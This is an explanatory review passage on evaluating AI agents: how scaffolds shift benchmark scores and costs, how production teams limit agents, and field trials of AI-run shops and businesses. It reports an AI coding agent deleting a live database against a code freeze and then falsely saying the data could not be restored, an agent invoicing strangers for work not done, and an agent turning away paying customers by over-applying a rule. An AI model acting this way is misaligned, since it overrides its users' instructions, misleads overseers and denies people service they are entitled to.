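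Flips are better at revealing some differences than others. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p in one scaffold and q in another. One run in each scaffold gives different results with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same scaffold differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which averages p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting gives

extra flips from changing the scaffold = (p − q)²

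averaged over tasks. If each scaffold always solved 5% of tasks that the other always failed, their average success could be equal, but changing the scaffold would produce 10 points more flips than a rerun. If one scaffold instead raised the chance of success by 10 points on every task, there would be only one point more. The flip counts are therefore good evidence against large differences on particular tasks, but not against a modest improvement everywhere. For that, the confidence intervals on the average matter more.

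#### The exceptions

Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, likely because of how OpenCode handles very long responses. All the scaffolds limit the length of a single response. When Qwen reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, while OpenCode ended the run, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Liu and Han then reran 73 tasks on which the limit had ended an OpenCode run. With a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, which fits this explanation but could be due to chance.

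With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and then 20, an average difference of 14 percentage points. On the larger set, the model did almost equally well in both scaffolds. The best scaffold for one model can therefore be the worst for another, and an advantage on hard tasks may not carry over to easier ones.

Changes within a scaffold seemed to matter even less. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and also tried a version from a year earlier. Claude Opus 5's score on the hard tasks never changed by more than one task. But 45 tasks are too few to rule out moderate effects. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time would take 445 tasks.

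They also ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each scaffold on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals exclude any difference between scaffolds larger than 2 points. On 150 data analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the other.

### Accounting, AI research and safety tests

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, compared a simple loop with a scaffold that the finance company Ramp helped design. The second scaffold blocks repeated identical tool calls, checks each call before running it and lets the model delegate parts of the work to other agents. Across eight models and 160 accounting tasks, the average share of requirements met was only 1.2 percentage points higher with the second scaffold. Grok 4.5's gain of 7.5 points was the only statistically significant change.

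The new scaffold may have done so little because blocking repeated calls can't prevent mistakes of reasoning. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three strongest models in the simple loop. None involved incorrect use of tools, and most were mistakes of reasoning, such as treating a director's report as a donor's written permission to spend restricted money.

On 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, the choice of scaffold affected models' average scores more than their best scores. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each model's own scaffold. Each model ran each task three times in each scaffold, with scores from 0 to 1. The average of each model's best scores differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. Averaged over all runs, Kimi K2.7 Code scored 0.055 higher in its own scaffold than in Claude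 Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.019 higher. The three models ranked in the same order in each scaffold.

Scaffolds can also change how safe a model appears to be. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on questions from four safety tests, both directly and through three scaffolds. The share of safe answers fell by 0.8 percentage points with a ReAct loop, and by the same amount with a pair of agents in which one criticised the other. It fell by 7.3 points with a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers.

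Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split a question. The model calls that worked on the parts then had to treat the question as open-ended. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave each whole question to three calls and combined their answers. On open-ended questions, this produced 837 safe or correct answers out of 1,100, compared with 843 for a direct call.

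The averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On questions that test whether a model simply agrees with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised Llama 4's by 19. These were single questions rather than long tasks, so the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to how a refund agent would perform. But a scaffold that splits up a claim could lose important details in the same way.

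### Why the gaps differ

Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, tested office agents on simulated email, calendar, document and chat services, with five runs per task. In a scaffold called OpenClaw, six models completed 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks without instructions for using the services. With documentation and a page of general rules, they completed 39% to 63%.

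Without those additions, GPT-5.4 completed 1% of tasks in OpenClaw and 30% in Codex, whose built-in tools gave the model some of the missing information. With them, success rates in OpenClaw and the model makers' own scaffolds differed by no more than 6 percentage points. A comparison can therefore show a large gap between scaffolds because one leaves out something essential.

The adapter, the software that connects a scaffold to the benchmark, can also change the score. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues that found a 27-point range across five scaffolds with the same model. One of those scaffolds scored 19% with a minimal adapter and 73% with a complete one. A low score may therefore be due only to a poor adapter.

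Developers can also fit a scaffold too closely to the test. The general rules in *CLAWSBENCH* came from studying failures on largely the same tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller on new tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* measured this more directly. Claude Opus 4.8 revised a scaffold four times based on another model's attempts at three tasks. The average score of that model, LongCat-2.0, rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind. The gain was 0.03 with GPT-5.5 on that kind of task, and there was no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

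Chance and selection probably explain some of the rest. Many comparisons use a single run on a few dozen tasks, and readers tend to remember the largest difference. Starace's 28-point gap was the largest of ten, and the largest of several noisy measurements is usually an overestimate.

But the effects of some pairings are too large and too consistent to dismiss. OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash appeared in two separate runs, and PI's missing time limit stopped agents on many tasks. An average over several models would hide both effects. An airline that already knows which model it will use should give more weight to that model's results than to the average.

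### What the choice of scaffold costs

Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in success. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard coding tasks, Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much. Each task that GLM solved cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement in success from the more expensive scaffold.

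Almost all the cost difference comes from text that the scaffold resends to the model at every step. This text includes the instructions and tool descriptions, which take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, and the history of the run, which grows with each action. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code took 104, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions, and the airline can't predict its bill from the length of the system prompt.

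A cheaper scaffold can also perform better. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 38 tasks in PI at $4.66 per task and 33 in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task. A company could buy four runs in PI for the price of one in DeepSeek Harness. If a vote or a reliable check could pick out the right answer, the extra runs might improve results more than switching scaffolds does.

### Whether a higher score means greater reliability

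Most of these experiments report average success, which can rise while pass^k falls. Suppose the refund agent in its current scaffold always handles 80 of 100 test requests correctly and always fails on the other 20. In a new scaffold, it always gets 60 right and succeeds 60% of the time on each of the other 40. Its average success rate rises from 80% to 84%, but its pass^3 falls from 80% to about 69%.

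Few comparisons give enough information to rule this out. The customer service tests of JevAct, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, did report pass^3 with and without the checks. Starace ran every question three times but reported only averages. Benchek and colleagues reported pass^8 only for the simple loop, where the highest score was 2.6%, so their results don't show whether Ramp's scaffold made agents more consistent.

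Liu and Han's reruns allow a rough estimate of pass^2, the share of tasks solved in both of two runs. It equals the average success rate minus half the share of results that flipped, because a flipped task counts as half a success in the average but adds nothing to pass^2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged between 82% and 84% on the larger coding set in all three scaffolds, and 6% to 8% of its results flipped in a rerun. Its pass^2 was therefore between about 78% and 81% in every scaffold, so none of them made the model much more consistent than the others did.

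The results from *Beyond Final Scores* are more encouraging. Kimi's average rose by 0.055 in its own scaffold, while its best scores hardly changed. If the best of three runs stayed the same, the other two must have improved by an average of about 0.08. This suggests that the scaffold prevented some bad runs, but comparing the worst of the three scores would test this directly. GPT-5.5's gain of 0.019, from only 36 tasks, could easily be due to chance.

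Scaffolds can also change the kind of mistake an agent makes. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 570 simulated tasks, three times each. To pass, an agent had to find the necessary evidence before it acted, for example by confirming that a charge was a duplicate before refunding it. Each model ran in its maker's scaffold and in a shared ReAct loop. Four models scored 3 to 5 points higher in their maker's scaffold, though only DeepSeek's gain was clearly more than chance. GLM-5.2 scored 7 points lower in its maker's scaffold.

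In tasks that called for one action, GLM-5.2 succeeded about equally often in both scaffolds, in 32% and 31% of cases. In its maker's scaffold, it acted before it had the evidence in 66% of cases and failed to act in 1%. In the ReAct loop, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. At a refund desk, the model would pay many unchecked claims in the first scaffold and leave many valid claims unpaid in the second, which is the easier mistake to correct. Average success and pass^k would not show this difference, so the airline also has to count each kind of failure separately when it compares scaffolds.

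## Agents in actual use

Teams that run agents for real users mostly rely on short tasks, fixed procedures and people who check the results. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 such teams and surveyed 306 developers between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 respondents whose agent was in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

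| Practice | Share of teams | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use models without changing their weights | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
| Fix the sequence of tasks in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| Evaluate without a benchmark | 15 of 20 | Interviews |
| Allow at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% of 60 | Survey |
| Allow fewer than 5 steps | 47% of 60 | Survey |
| Have people check the outputs | 74% of 31 | Survey |
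| Have a language model judge the outputs | 52% of 31 | Survey |

The interviewed teams gave practical reasons for not retraining. Fine-tuning takes a lot of work, and a team has to repeat it whenever the provider replaces the model. A new model can also break prompts and workflows designed for the old one, so some teams keep both running.

Teams restrict what their agents can do to make them reliable. One agent that investigates faults in online services can read data but cannot change anything, so an engineer has to act on its report. Another prepares requests for medical insurance approval and always goes through the same three stages: coverage, medical necessity and risks. Many teams release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there. Even so, 38% of survey respondents ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, compared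 with 17% for compliance.

These answers describe how teams work, but not how well their agents perform. A team that reports human checking may not know how carefully its employees still read outputs after checking many in a day. The samples are also small and came partly from the researchers' own networks. Even if the 31 teams that described their evaluation methods were a random sample, the 74% would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The main results also cover only agents that reached users. Teams whose projects failed may also have used step limits and human review, so the results can't show that these practices made the agents succeed.

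### What usage logs show

Logs record what people did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and about a million tool calls by agents that customers run on its models.

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

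Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the data on experience cover only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

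Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments. Timing also mattered in DMAIC-Bench's factory tasks, where agents often carried on after finding a result that should have made them stop.

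Of the individual tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% is also a poor measure of how often whole tasks include an irreversible action. At that rate, an agent that makes 125 calls per task takes one irreversible action per task on average. A refund agent that makes ten calls and then issues a payment may take an irreversible action for every customer it pays.

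#### Failures nobody noticed

A log contains an interruption only if the user saw a reason to interrupt. If a developer approves everything automatically and accepts a program with a hidden fault, the session looks like a success. The fault may appear weeks later, in a system the agent's provider can't see.

This makes apparent improvements hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, or people may have paid less attention. Anthropic also reports that the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, which favours the first explanation, but Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In the experiments on checking, models tended to miss errors in their own work.

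A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, but the larger sample doesn't make unnoticed failures any easier to find. Users also chose which work to give the agent, and probably held back some tasks they expected it to do badly.

An airline's own records would have the same gap. Suppose the refund agent gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, refusing 25 valid claims and paying 25 invalid ones. If ten of the wrongly refused customers complain and nobody reports an undeserved payment, the recorded error rate would be 1% instead of 5%. The agent would also look too strict, although it wrongly pays claims as often as it wrongly refuses them. A random sample of 200 decisions for an employee to review would contain about ten errors on average, half of each kind.

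### A shop run by a model

A field trial can follow one agent closely enough to find many of the failures that logs don't show. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with no training for the job, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran the trial with Anthropic and restocked the shelves.

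The shop lost money. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six soft drinks that cost $15 online. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, such as better prompts and business tools.

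Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes changes that let the agent see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. The agent's prompt also told it to research the price and delivery time before making an offer. After these changes, weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes.

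Another change was adding a second agent, based on the same model, to manage the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop even more per sale. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the manager shared the shopkeeper's blind spots and may have made things worse. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more successful, possibly because its job was clearly separate.

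The trial can't show how much the new scaffold contributed, because Anthropic also replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4 and then with Sonnet 4.5. Customer behavior changed too, since employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

The improved shop was still easy to exploit. Both the shopkeeper and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that US law forbids it. Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. An agent can therefore make a profit from friendly customers but fail quickly with hostile ones, and an agent running an airline's refund desk will deal with both.

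#### Later trials

Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm run by a Gemini model. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent arranged electricity, permits and suppliers competently but managed daily orders badly. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It also ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others. An Andon Labs employee suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window.

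Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. The café was still unprofitable in November 2026. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often costs at least as much as the day's revenue. A human manager might also struggle to attract customers there, so the losses alone don't measure the agent's reliability, and the gloves are better evidence of it.

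The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, started 15 businesses at once, which makes its results less dependent on a single case. Three current models each ran five online businesses they had devised themselves, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) adds in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000 and that the losses exclude the cost of running the models.

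| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent little. It even turned away paying customers because it applied a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Its lead over Fable is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

Similar models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), five models started with $500 and a simulated vending machine and had between $9,235 and $15,515 on average after a simulated year. The comparison is unfair to the real businesses, since a new company rarely makes a profit in three days, but a good result in a simulated shop is still weak evidence that a model can run a real one.

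### What an average leaves out

Agents with the same score can do very different amounts of harm. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) gave each of seven agents $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, so they all scored the same on revenue. Muse paused itself for more than 40 hours at a stretch, while Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately.

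A single action can also outweigh many correct ones. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent in an experiment that lasted 12 days, according to NDTV. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to show every proposed change before making it, according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it, according to Fortune (2025).

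If the agent had taken 1,000 actions by then and made no other mistake, its step accuracy would have been 99.9%, which looks excellent on a benchmark. A tester who saw only that figure would not have known that the remaining 0.1% could include deleting a company's records.

Replit had not separated the development database, where an agent can experiment, from the production database, which holds the real data. Lemkin's instructions existed only as text, and the agent's permissions allowed it to act against them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating the two databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures either limit what the agent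 can do or make damage easier to repair, so they don't depend on the model following instructions better.

The agent's account of the incident is weak evidence. It wrote that it had "panicked", but a model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may have nothing to do with the cause. Its statement about restoring the data was false. The full trajectory of commands and responses would be better evidence.

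Public registers of incidents can be wrong too. The OECD's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which was partly written by AI, refers to permanent data loss. But Lemkin himself wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the restoration did work. Anyone who used the register to estimate how severe agents' failures are would overestimate this one.

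We also can't tell from this incident how often such deletions happen. That would require knowing how many times Replit's agent had access to a live database and how many other deletions users never reported. A single reported deletion is consistent with a rate of one in 10,000 projects or one in ten million. But a company can fix this kind of fault without knowing the rate, because one case is enough to show that a permission was too broad.

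### How this fits with the experiments

Errors compound with each step, which favours short tasks. The step limits that teams report are consistent with this, but only loosely, because teams also limit steps to get faster responses.

The shop's manager more closely matches Lu and colleagues' finding that models accept more wrong answers from models similar to themselves. It was built on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved most of the shopkeeper's bad requests. Both kinds of evidence also show the value of enforcing rules in code. Most of GPT-4.1's gain on airline tasks with JevAct came from checks in ordinary code, and Replit protected its customers' data by changing permissions.

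Lost context caused trouble in two of Andon Labs' businesses. The agent running the café forgot orders, and Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent running a shop in San Francisco lost track of a lateness policy it had written. Short benchmark tasks rarely test for this, because they end while everything the agent needs still fits in its context.

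Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a separate model score its confidence in each of an agent's outputs, and they send the low-scoring ones to experts. In the Princeton experiment, however, most agents' confidence ratings were little better than chance for identifying their own mistakes on airline tasks. A separate model may do better than an agent rating itself, but the teams also check a random sample of the high-scoring outputs, which would reveal mistakes the model had missed.

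Anthropic argues from its logs that models can already handle more independence than people give them. One reason is that METR measured a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasts longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how long tasks take people and the second how long the agent runs. A user who needs the agent to succeed much more than half the time also has good reason to step in much earlier, so short turns may reflect sound judgment rather than unused ability.

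Andon Labs is trying to combine the strengths of real deployments and simulations by copying the state of a real business into a simulation and continuing from there, as ZenML describes. Real deployments can't be repeated, while a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. An airline could use the same method on a difficult claim by restoring the booking, messages and policy as they stood just before the agent's decision, then running the agent 20 times with payments disconnected. This would show whether a wrong refund was a rare error or one the agent makes nearly every time.
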